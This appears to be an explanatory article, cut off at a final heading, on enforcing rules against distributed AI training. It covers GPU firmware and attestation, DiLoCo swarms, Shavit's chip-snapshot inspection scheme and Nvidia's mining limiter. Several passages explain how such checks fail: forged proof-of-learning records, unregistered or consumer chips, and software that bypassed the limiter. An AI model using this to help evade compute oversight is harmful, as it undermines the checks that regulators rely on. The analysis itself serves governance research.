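# Firmware monitoring and rapid takedown of distributed AI training

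## What firmware does and how a training swarm works

Firmware monitoring and rapid takedown are two proposed ways of enforcing rules on AI training that is spread across many machines instead of housed in one data centre. Firmware is software stored on a device that controls its hardware at the lowest level, below the driver and the operating system. Monitoring proposals would use the firmware of AI chips to reveal or limit what the chips do. A takedown is a coordinated action that stops a distributed operation by removing its machines, coordinators or services. Police and technology companies already use takedowns against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers.

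Interest in both ideas comes from a weak point in existing rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 ways to regulate AI through hardware and gives three reasons why governments chose computing power as a target. First, a training run needs buildings and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders can detect. Second, export controls and licences can keep advanced chips from particular buyers. Third, the number of operations is a measurable proxy for what a model can do. A run is easiest to detect when all its hardware is in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that the largest runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households. Newer methods let developers divide a run among separate sites that exchange data over ordinary internet connections. A group of geographically separate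 machines that train one model together is called a training swarm, and each site or machine in it is a node.

### The layers of a GPU system

Most AI training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many multiplications in parallel. A GPU system has five layers, and different people control different layers.

| Layer | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Trains or runs the model | The user, or the tenant who rents the machine |
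| Operating system | Shares the machine among programs | The owner or the cloud company |
| Driver | Passes work to the chip and carries the firmware files | The manufacturer publishes it; the machine's administrator installs it |
| Firmware | Starts the chip and manages its resources | The manufacturer writes and signs it |
| Chip | Does the arithmetic and stores secret keys | The manufacturer designs it; the owner has it in hand |

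Each layer relies on the one below it, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a white paper for Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. That makes firmware attractive to regulators. The owner can remove a monitoring program from the operating system, but firmware sits beneath everything the owner installs.

On Nvidia's GPUs, a small processor inside the chip, the GPU System Processor, does most of this work. Its firmware files arrive with the driver. Nvidia's driver manual, in *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, says that every GPU since the Turing generation of 2018 uses them by default. Gaming cards have the same processor, and Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports firmware for the consumer RTX 20, 30 and 40 series. Nvidia could therefore add a function to cards it has already sold,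 including consumer cards, by publishing a new driver. The function would reach each card when its owner installed that driver.

Outsiders would have trouble checking what such a function did. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) studied the security of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip commonly used as a unit of AI computing capacity. They could read the parts of the driver that run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, because Nvidia publishes that code. Nvidia does not publish the code for the firmware or for the part of the driver that applications use to reach the chip, so the researchers had to infer how these behave by intercepting traffic between driver and chip and comparing it with Nvidia's patents.

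### Telemetry, secure boot and attestation

Telemetry means the readings a chip reports about itself, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, recorded a typical set over six hours on a rented RTX 5090, a consumer card, during a stress test that trained nothing: median utilisation of 100%, 26.5 GiB of memory in use, 62 °C and 384 watts. A training run might produce similar numbers, so readings this coarse can show that a card is busy but not what it is doing.

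Ansari, drawing on work by the research organisation RAND, lists more detailed counters on the H100, which track floating-point operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering if the owner wants to defeat it.

Secure boot lets a chip run only firmware that Nvidia has signed with its private key. Gu and colleagues traced the sequence on the H100. A security processor starts first, from code fixed in the silicon. The driver then gives it the firmware for the GPU System Processor, along with hashes (short digital fingerprints of the files) and signatures. The security processor verifies the first file and lets it run, and that file verifies and loads the main one. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that hardware prevents any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset. As long as secure boot holds,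 no owner, government or treaty body can install altered or new firmware unless Nvidia signs it. Any firmware scheme on these chips therefore needs Nvidia's cooperation or a law that compels it.

Attestation lets somebody elsewhere confirm the result. It is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about which firmware or software it is running. On the H100, in the account of Gu and colleagues, it works like this:

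1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip.
2. At start-up, the chip combines a fused secret with hashes of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs reports.
3. The checking party collects five certificates that link the chip to Nvidia's root certificate, and queries an Nvidia service to see whether the company has revoked any of them.
4. The chip returns a signed report with 64 records, each holding a hash of some component such as a firmware file or a setting.
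5. The checking party compares the hashes with reference values from Nvidia. A mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

Intel runs an attestation service that covers two Nvidia data-centre chips, the H100 and the newer B200, and accepts up to eight GPUs in one request (Intel, 2026). Ansari's survey, which gives the lack of multi-GPU support as the central limitation, is therefore partly out of date, though eight is still far fewer than the thousands of chips in a large training run. A sample result from Intel's service lists the chip's model, its driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is off. It does not describe the program that ran or count its operations. Attestation could prove that a chip runs monitoring firmware, but somebody would still have to write firmware that does the monitoring.

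The two functions also conflict on existing hardware. Attestation on the H100 is part of confidential computing, a mode that shields a customer's data from whoever operates the machine. According to Nvidia, the chip switches off all its performance counters in that mode because an attacker could use them to infer what the customer is doing. A regulator who wanted both trustworthy firmware and a count of operations would need a different design.

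Consumer cards have the firmware but lack a way to prove which firmware is installed. Alpay and Alpay point out that vendor attestation requires data-centre parts, so it is unavailable to a tenant on a consumer card. Having a Blackwell chip, from the generation after the H100's, does not guarantee attestation either. A thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, rules out confidential computing on the DGX Spark, a desktop machine built around a Blackwell chip. Alpay and Alpay offer a partial substitute, a program that recognises an individual GPU by tiny differences in how long its memory takes to respond. It told an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, but those are different products, which are easier to tell apart than two copies of the same card. The program also works only if the host is willing to run it, and it is not designed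 to show which firmware is installed.

### One training step, and how many machines can share it

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters or weights. Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model computes predictions for text whose continuation is already known. The backward pass then calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the error in those predictions. The resulting list is called the gradient. Finally, a rule called the optimiser uses the gradient to move each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A full run repeats this step many thousands of times.

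The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism. Every replica (a node, or a group of nodes, that holds one full copy of the model) processes a different portion of the data and computes its own gradient. The replicas average their gradients and apply the same update. With K replicas, parameters θ, gradients g₁ to g_K and a step size η, the basic rule is

θ ← θ − η × (g₁ + … + g_K) / K

All copies stay identical, but this requires an exchange after every step. Inside a data centre, the delay is tolerable. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, a step takes 4 seconds and the exchange 1 second, so communication uses 20% of the time.

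The same scheme is too slow over the internet. A model with 10 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. A connection of 100 megabits per second needs 1,600 seconds, about 27 minutes, to send one copy. A replica that computes each step in 4 seconds and sends its numbers after every step would therefore wait about 27 minutes between steps.

DiLoCo, a family of methods that began with a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, makes the exchanges rare. All replicas start from the same parameters, and each trains alone for many steps, up to about 500, with an ordinary optimiser. Each replica then sends the changes in its parameters. A second optimiser uses the average of these changes to update the shared model, which goes back to every replica for the next round. The second optimiser matters because replicas drift apart when they train separately,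 and Kryś and colleagues warn that simply synchronising less often severely degrades the result.

| Exchange | Computing between exchanges | One-way transfer of 20 GB | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 100 Mbit/s | 4 seconds | 27 minutes | 0.25% |
| Every 500 steps, 100 Mbit/s | 33 minutes | 27 minutes | 56% |
| Every 500 steps, 1 Gbit/s | 33 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 93% |

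The table assumes that a replica stops training while it sends data. Later versions of DiLoCo do both at once, so even the slower line could in principle keep up, because sending takes 27 minutes and the training between exchanges takes 33. Other low-communication methods reduce the data sent in each exchange instead of the number of exchanges. INTELLECT-1, a model of about this size, was trained over the internet by nodes that synchronised once every 38 minutes.

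It is less clear how good the resulting models are. Kryś and colleagues cite early studies in which low-communication training matched or beat conventional training, with results that improved as models grew. The models that startups had trained across continents by mid-2025, which had around 10 billion parameters, scored below conventional models of similar size. Their makers were mostly trying to show that such training was possible, so the lower scores may be weak evidence about the method.

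DiLoCo on its own requires each replica to hold the whole model, and training a model takes far more memory than storing it. A common setup keeps about 16 bytes per parameter, for the weights, the gradient and the optimiser's running averages. That comes to 160 gigabytes for the 10-billion-parameter model, five times the memory of an RTX 5090. Pipeline parallelism splits the model's layers among nodes, so that no single node has to hold all of it. Each node runs its layers and sends the intermediate results to the next node, and the backward pass goes through the same nodes in reverse. Operators split each batch into small pieces so that the nodes can work on different pieces at the same time.

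The chain must send data between nodes at every step. For a model whose layers are 4,096 numbers wide, one passage of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) produces about 34 megabytes of intermediate results at each junction, which take 2.7 seconds to send at 100 Mbit/s. A batch may contain hundreds of passages. Kryś and colleagues considered it an open question whether reductions in traffic like DiLoCo's were possible in a pipeline. A swarm can combine the two methods, with a pipeline inside each replica and DiLoCo between replicas. In a takedown, removing one node from a pipeline stalls that replica until a substitute arrives, while removing a whole replica under DiLoCo leaves every other copy intact.

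Reinforcement learning, which developers use after the main training to improve a model's reasoning, is even easier to spread across many computers. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a scoring rule grades them, and the weights change only after that. Kryś and colleagues put the ratio of forward to backward passes as high as 1,000 to 1. Most contributors need only generate text and send it in with the scores. A single Apple M3 Ultra computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can generate text with DeepSeek-R1, a model of 671 billion parameters.

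### One operator or many

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, which policy debates often conflate. In distributed training, a central party coordinates a run across several distant sites, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4.5 using more than one data centre. In decentralised training, a community supplies the machines and no central party coordinates them. Kryś and colleagues give INTELLECT-1 as an example. The two use largely the same techniques, but only distributed training has a central operator that a regulator can contact.

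Pure decentralisation was still a goal when Kryś and colleagues wrote. Most networks kept a server that synchronised the replicas, or an organisation that assigned work and monitored the machines, and a takedown could target either. A true peer-to-peer network would have neither. Its nodes would join without anyone's approval, check one another's work cryptographically and regroup when some dropped out. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, gives a rough idea of how large such a pool might grow. It had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, but Kryś and colleagues caution that its workload differs too much from AI training for a direct comparison.

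### What makes a run unauthorised

Training a model on one's own hardware is generally lawful, and existing compute thresholds do not change that. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, or a cluster size, above which a rule applies. Training computation is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), and a common estimate for language models is 6 FLOP per parameter per token of training text. A 10-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

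The EU AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 170 times as much, pose systemic risk. Their developers must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents. Ansari classifies the Act as compute licensing, but it imposes duties on developers and doesn't require a permit before training. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, similarly applies above 10²⁶ FLOP and requires developers to publish safety information and report critical incidents. Ansari finds that the existing regimes rely on figures developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. In a swarm, no single machine's records would show the total compute.

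The best-known cluster threshold came from US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and the Trump administration revoked in January 2025. It required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second (roughly 100,000 H100s) and joined by networks faster than 100 gigabits per second. A swarm on 100-megabit-per-second lines would have been a thousand times too slow to meet the network condition.

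A training run is unauthorised if it breaches a treaty or licensing regime, breaks a cloud company's rental terms, or uses hijacked computers. People have proposed such treaties and regimes, but no government has adopted one. For example, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would cover clusters with more capacity than 16 H100 chips. Hijacking computers is a crime whatever they are used to train. Volunteers who lend their own gaming cards to a swarm fit none of these categories today. Most proposed chip rules exempt consumer devices, so they would not cover these volunteers either.

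### The five steps of a response

Stopping an unauthorised run takes five steps: detection, attribution, legal authorisation, disruption and prevention of a restart. Detection means learning that the run exists. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing. But each company sees only its own customers, and nobody keeps such records for privately owned machines. Kryś and colleagues think traffic volumes and internet addresses might reveal a run spread over several clouds, if the companies shared this data.

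Attribution links the activity to particular machines and the people responsible for them. A swarm may involve an organiser, volunteers who joined knowingly, and people whose computers were hijacked without their knowledge, and an authority would treat each differently. Identity checks on cloud customers help only with rented chips.

Legal authorisation can be quick or very slow. A cloud company can suspend an account under its own contract, but seizing a server or ordering an internet provider to cut off a subscriber generally requires a court order or a statute in each country the swarm spans.

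Disruption is the takedown itself. None of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's survey is a coordinated takedown of scattered machines. The closest are suspending cloud accounts, which companies already do, and disabling chips remotely, which Ansari thinks needs more research and faces strong political objections. A partial takedown may achieve little because DiLoCo tolerates nodes joining and leaving during training. A swarm of 20 equal replicas that loses five keeps about three quarters of its computing capacity and continues training.

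Preventing a restart may be the hardest step, because training can resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. In the 10-billion-parameter example, a checkpoint is a 20-gigabyte file, which fits on a memory stick. If one copy survives, the organisers lose only the work done since it was saved, and they can continue once they find other machines. An authority would have to find every copy or stop the organisers from getting enough chips to resume training.

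## Weight snapshots saved by the chip: Shavit's 2023 proposal

A saved copy of the weights lets organisers resume a run, but it is also evidence that the run took place. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an inspection system based on that evidence. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. Developers would keep records of how they trained each model, and inspectors would check snapshots from a random sample of chips against those records. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that inspectors knew which ones existed. Shavit modelled the system on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The design is high-level, and the paper lists several unsolved problems.

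### What the chip records

A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a part of the weights, called a shard, and updates it after every training step. Under the proposal, firmware would briefly freeze the chip at random moments, copy the shard to the owner's storage and compute a hash of it. The firmware would either store the hash on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or send it with the chip's signature to a server that the inspectors trust. Random timing stops the owner from preparing for a snapshot. Shavit's calculations assume one snapshot every ten days on average. The rate is low because each freeze may hold up every other chip in the run.

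A shard contains millions or billions of numbers. Even if each number were rounded to a single bit, there would be far more than 2^1,000,000 possible shards, so two different runs have practically no chance of producing the same one. A snapshot therefore identifies a run much more specifically than a reading of power draw or temperature does.

The firmware needs the location of the weights in memory, which varies between training programs. Shavit suggests saving the running code as well, so that inspectors can work out the layout afterwards. It is harder to distinguish training from other work done on the same chips, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to do this, though researchers have since tried using telemetry. Until there is a reliable method, some chips would have to run without the logging firmware, and the guarantee would cover only chips whose owners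 had opened them to monitoring.

### How inspectors check the developer's records

A hash on its own tells an inspector very little. The developer must also keep a training transcript, which consists of the settings (including the seed for random numbers), the training data in order, and checkpoints from along the way. The check then runs as follows:

1. The developer reports the hashes that its chips have logged, together with hashes of the matching transcripts.
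2. Inspectors choose chips at random and either visit them or have the servers brought to a neutral site. They check each serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
3. The developer loads the actual transcript into a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have checked and cut off from outside networks. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes.
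4. The cluster retrains a few short segments of the run, each from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results with the saved weights.
5. If they agree, the cluster tests whether the run obeyed the rules, for example on total computation or on the kind of data used.

The fourth step comes from Proof-of-Learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to help developers prove that a model is theirs. Suppose that W(i) is a checkpoint, W(i+k) is the one saved k steps later, and W′(i+k) is what the cluster gets by retraining from W(i). The segment passes if

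‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε

The tolerance ε allows for small hardware errors, which make even two identical runs diverge. Retraining selected segments takes much less compute than repeating the whole run.

The inspectors see hashes, a pass or a fail, and perhaps basic figures such as the distance between two checkpoints, but never the weights, the data or the settings. The trusted cluster has no permanent storage, and the developer can verify that it has no outside connection. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could in principle replace the cluster, but Shavit judged them too inefficient for long training runs on models with billions of parameters.

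### Why consumer devices are exempt

Shavit leaves consumer devices out, partly because enforcing rules on them would mean watching what private citizens do with their own computers, which Shavit considers unacceptable. Shavit also argues that the largest training runs need data-centre chips anyway, because these exchange data much faster. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with other chips, compared with 64 for the RTX 4090, a gaming card.

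DiLoCo weakens the technical argument because it was designed to make fast links unnecessary. Shavit had already cited early research on training over slow connections and thought regulators might need a different approach if such training became practical. They could look for data centres directly, regulate the high-capacity switches that connect chips, or retrofit consumer cards with a monitoring processor. Regulating switches would do little about a swarm on home internet lines, and regulators would have to find the cards before they could retrofit them.

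### How many chips to inspect

One incriminating snapshot is enough, so inspectors can work from a sample. Suppose that k of C registered chips took part in a run. The chance that a randomly chosen chip was not involved is 1 − k/C, and the chance that s such chips all were not is that number multiplied by itself s times. The chance of finding at least one participant is therefore about

P = 1 − (1 − k/C)^s

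In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 registered chips belong to a swarm. Inspecting 300 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the swarm's. If only 200 of the swarm's 1,000 chips are registered, the chance falls to 45%, and inspectors would need to check about 1,500 chips to get back to 95%. If none of the swarm's chips are registered, inspecting registered chips can't find it.

Shavit's own formula also allows for the chance that a participating chip contains no snapshot. If chips save f snapshots per day on average, the probability of at least one in a monitoring period of M days is 1 − e^(−fM). With one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day period, that is 95%, which would lower the first result above only from 95% to 94%. The formula replaces k with the smallest number of chips that could do the job, H/(aT), where H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip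 performs per day, and T is the length of the run in days. To succeed with probability p, inspectors need in each period

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fM)))] × M/T

The table gives Shavit's estimates for a 90% chance of detection within 30 days of the end of a one-year run on H100s. The last two models are projections.

| Model | Training FLOP | H100s needed for a one-year run | Inspections per year, 100,000 chips | Inspections per year, 10 million chips |
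|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 10 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

The method works best against very large runs. For the 10-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, which takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train, the same formula gives about 127,000 inspections a year for a stock of 100,000 chips, or more than one per chip.

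Shavit also estimated the staff needed to catch a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, assuming a stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. This would require roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors each checking 1,000 chips, somewhat fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. The assumed stock may already be too low. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone.

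Spreading a run across sites does not defeat this kind of sampling, because inspectors draw chips from a list regardless of location. Shavit says the system covers runs split across several data centres, provided that each uses monitored chips. Using fewer chips for longer does not help the operator much either, because inspectors get more rounds of sampling. Even stretching a run to 100 times its length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Several owners who each contribute a few chips are harder to catch if inspectors audit only one of them. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as one pool, which is probably affordable only for the largest runs.

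The system is slow compared with a takedown. In these estimates, detection can come a month after training ends, when somebody may already have copied the model. Inspectors could catch a run in progress by lowering the threshold and sampling continuously, though this would require more inspections. Wherever the threshold is set, the system can also miss runs just above it, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the threshold looks legal. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold.

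### Four assumptions, and what a swarm does to them

**Trusted firmware.** The chipmaker would have to sign only firmware that keeps the log, and chips would have to refuse older versions. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat these protections, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage. Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic. They report that researchers on small budgets have broken the hardware security of leading companies, and that Nvidia's GPUs lack a region dedicated to security. Manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware flaws after sale, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. These problems apply equally to a single data centre and a swarm.

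**Physical access.** An inspector can check 1,000 chips a year if the chips are together in data centres or can easily be sent to a central site. In a swarm of private machines, each inspection could mean visiting a different address under a different country's law. Shavit also assumes that owners will cheat only if they can still appear compliant, so refusing an inspection counts as a sign of guilt. This assumption fits a company or government with a reputation to protect, but anonymous volunteers have much less to lose by refusing.

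Shavit's proposal needs training records that developers can't forge, but researchers have already produced fake records that pass the original Proof-of-Learning test. Shavit's version must also withstand a stronger opponent, who knows the true history of the run and may spend more computing power on the forgery than on the training. Shavit judges a protocol by how much computation it takes to check a record and to fake one. Finding a protocol whose records take little computation to check and provably a lot to fake is left as an open problem. One partial defence is to have the firmware log a hash of the developer's data and settings before training, which commits the developer to them. Another is for inspectors to keep some of their tests secret.

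Early commitment is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, the easiest kind of training to distribute, because its data cannot be known in advance. DiLoCo adds another difficulty because each replica's weights depend on updates from all the others. A volunteer with one machine could not produce a full transcript unless someone had kept everyone's data and updates.

The proposal assumes **a complete registry** of chips, and a swarm strains this assumption more than any other. Counting new data-centre chips looks feasible, since fewer than two dozen factories could make chips precisely enough in 2023. Governments could follow each chip from the factory to its owner and record resales (later treaty proposals also include chip registries). But hundreds of thousands of chips were already on the market when Shavit wrote, many without the necessary security features and some perhaps impossible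 to locate. The registry also deliberately excludes consumer cards. Shavit concedes that these unmonitored sources set a minimum size below which the system cannot reliably detect a run. That minimum rises as swarms of consumer cards become more capable.

### Later work, and chips on sale in 2026

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) continued research on training records in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Their protocol relies on models briefly remembering recent training examples unusually well, which lets an inspector test whether the claimed data were used at the claimed time. Their checks caught all known attacks on Proof-of-Learning, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that the protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning. Liu and Sharma (2026) argue in *Training Witnesses* that such statistical tests often miss undeclared data added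 to a run.

Liu and Sharma's alternative is a software log. At every step, it records a compressed fingerprint of the weights and links it cryptographically to the previous entry, and it replays random steps to check them. In their reference run on a 2-billion-parameter model, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. These results are encouraging, but frontier models are far larger, and the practical version depends on the trainer being unable to forge a disguised program on its own machine. The log also covers only the run it accompanies, so inspectors would still need something like Shavit's snapshots to find undeclared runs.

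Work on hardware has largely moved to other mechanisms. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, mention Shavit's transcripts as earlier work but concentrate on signed counts of computation, limits on how many chips can connect, location checks and expiring licences. They suggest that gaming GPUs could remain exempt from the rules, but want governments to review the exemption at least once a year. They warn that many of their mechanisms will no longer be enough if dangerous models become trainable on consumer devices. They expect decentralised training to most undermine limits on connected chips and attestation of what the chips are computing, because a verifier may not be able to tell how large the effective cluster is.

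Baker and colleagues keep the retraining checks, trusted clusters and chip tracking, and add devices outside the chip, such as network taps and power sensors. These separate devices avoid the need to trust the chip under inspection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops this approach with a gateway that records a cluster's traffic for later checking. Such a gateway suits a known data centre, but a swarm of home computers has no obvious place to install one.

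On-site inspection has kept more support than logging by the chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors, four include verification on the chip, and four include cryptographic proof of training. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) credits Shavit with the idea of saving snapshots, estimates that it needs one to five years of work, and considers it worth trying on existing chips.

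No AI chip on sale in 2026 appears to keep such a log. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that even the H100 has no built-in sealed logging. Ansari puts proof of training among the least mature mechanisms. He cites an estimate that hardware controls on chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years to get enough of them into use. If chipmakers began in late 2026, data-centre chips would be widely covered between about 2032 and 2034.

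## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining in consumer cards

Shavit's system and most later chip proposals do not cover consumer cards, so the closest precedent for controlling them comes from a commercial product. In February 2021 Nvidia began selling gaming cards that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slowed it to about half speed. The company later labelled such cards "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Within 15 months, outside programmers had restored full mining speed on nearly all of them.

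At that time, Ethereum awarded new coins to the first person whose computer guessed a number that, combined with a batch of recent transactions, produced a hash below a set target. GPUs were good at this, and the coins were worth a lot. A card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second, usually given in millions (MH/s).

### Why Nvidia slowed its own cards

*NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) put a miner's earnings at about $15 a day from one RTX 3090, the top gaming card of the period. Miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors, and gamers found empty shelves. Nvidia announced the limit on 18 February 2021 to get its GeForce gaming cards to gamers, according to *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021). The BBC's *Nvidia limits crypto-mining on new graphics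 card* reported that Nvidia targeted Ethereum because it paid better than any other coin mined on GPUs and so probably caused most of the demand.

Nvidia had a commercial motive too. On the day it announced the limit, it also announced the CMP, a range of mining cards without display outputs. Because gamers have no use for these cards, miners can't flood the second-hand market with them when mining collapses, as they did with gaming cards in 2018. Miners had less reason to want a CMP, since the best model reached 86 MH/s at 320 watts, while an unrestricted RTX 3080 reached 98 MH/s at 224 watts and could be resold. The limiter would cut the RTX 3080 to about 49 MH/s, which made the CMP much more attractive by comparison.

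### What the limiter looked for

The announcement mentioned only the driver. Smith and Cutress doubted that this would hold for long, because once one driver had been altered, everyone could use it. Nvidia replied that the driver was only part of the system. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, whose headline turned out to be wrong, quotes the company's description of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card BIOS (firmware stored on the card that starts it up). HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction* explains that the firmware accepted only drivers with the right cryptographic signature and the driver detected mining, so the firmware did not need to analyse what the card was computing.

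Nvidia published few technical details, but Ethereum mining was easy to single out. Smith (2021) notes in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* that its speed depended on memory bandwidth and that almost all its memory accesses went to random locations, unlike those of games or most other computing work. On an RTX 3060, the limiter cut the hash rate from 40–45 MH/s to 20–25 MH/s. Smith had not seen it react to any other use of the card. However, people could still mine several other coins at full speed.

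### How the limit failed

| Date | Event | Ethereum mining speed on limited cards |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | RTX 3060 goes on sale | About 50% of full speed |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases a driver without the full limiter | 100% on some RTX 3060 systems |
| May 2021 | Nvidia ships revised cards | About 50% |
| August 2021 | Third-party software recovers part of the loss | 68–70% |
| May 2022 | Third-party software recovers the rest | 100%, except on two models |
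| October 2022 | Nvidia drops the limiter | 100% |

On 12 March 2021, The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* (2021) corrected press claims that miners had already beaten the limit. Within days, Nvidia accidentally disabled it. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reports that a driver for developers included internal code that removed the limit in some configurations. The signature check did not block this driver because Nvidia had signed it, so the cards accepted it as genuine. The driver also had no expiry date. Nvidia withdrew it, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* found numerous copies already online.

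The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. Some other checks also still worked, including one on the width of the card's connection to the computer.

Nvidia fixed the limiter in new cards, shipping a revised RTX 3060 from mid-May and limited versions of the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti from late May. The BIOS on these cards blocked any driver older than a set version, which excluded drivers that lacked the limiter. Nvidia left the RTX 3090 unlimited because its $1,500 price gave miners a poorer return. A rule on training would instead cover the fastest cards first, since they contribute most to a swarm.

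The limiter on the revised cards lasted less than three months before mining software partly bypassed it. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported the bypass on 15 August. By 8 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash had announced software that restored full speed on every limited model except the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) describes the claim as independently verified. Those two models had a newer version of the limiter, and Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported soon afterwards that they had reached 90% of full speed. Earlier that year, a group calling itself Lapsus$ threatened to sell or publish data stolen from Nvidia unless the company removed the limiter, according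 to PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter*.

On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, which made the contest over the limiter irrelevant. In October, Nvidia released a driver without the limiter. PC Gamer tested the driver on an RTX 3080 Ti with Ethereum Classic, an Ethereum offshoot with a nearly identical algorithm, and the hash rate rose from 75 to 103 MH/s (*Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, 2022).

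### Whether it put miners off

The limiter only had to make mining less profitable, but there is little evidence that it did even that. Over 80% of the current-generation gaming cards Nvidia shipped in the quarter to the start of August 2021 had the limiter, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*. TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* suggested that most cards had therefore gone to gamers. But the figure only measures shipments, and miners could buy limited cards too.

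Sales of the CMP are more informative. They came to $266 million that quarter, below the $400 million Nvidia had expected, and the company forecast a "minimal contribution" from then on. Miners should have bought more CMPs if the limiter had made gaming cards unattractive to them, although demand for any mining hardware also depends on the price of the coin. PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs* reports NiceHash's claim that the limit "did not discourage miners at all", but NiceHash was not a neutral source because it made its money from miners.

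Miners kept trying to remove the limit because it reduced their profits. In March 2021 an unlimited RTX 3060 made a profit of around $5 a day, so at its launch price of $329 (shops often charged more) it paid for itself in about 66 days. Halving the hash rate halves the income but not necessarily the electricity bill, so the limit would have reduced each card's profit by at least $2.50 a day. A miner with 1,000 cards could therefore gain $2,500 or more a day by removing it. Once somebody had written software to remove the limit, other miners only had to install it.

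### Cards already sold

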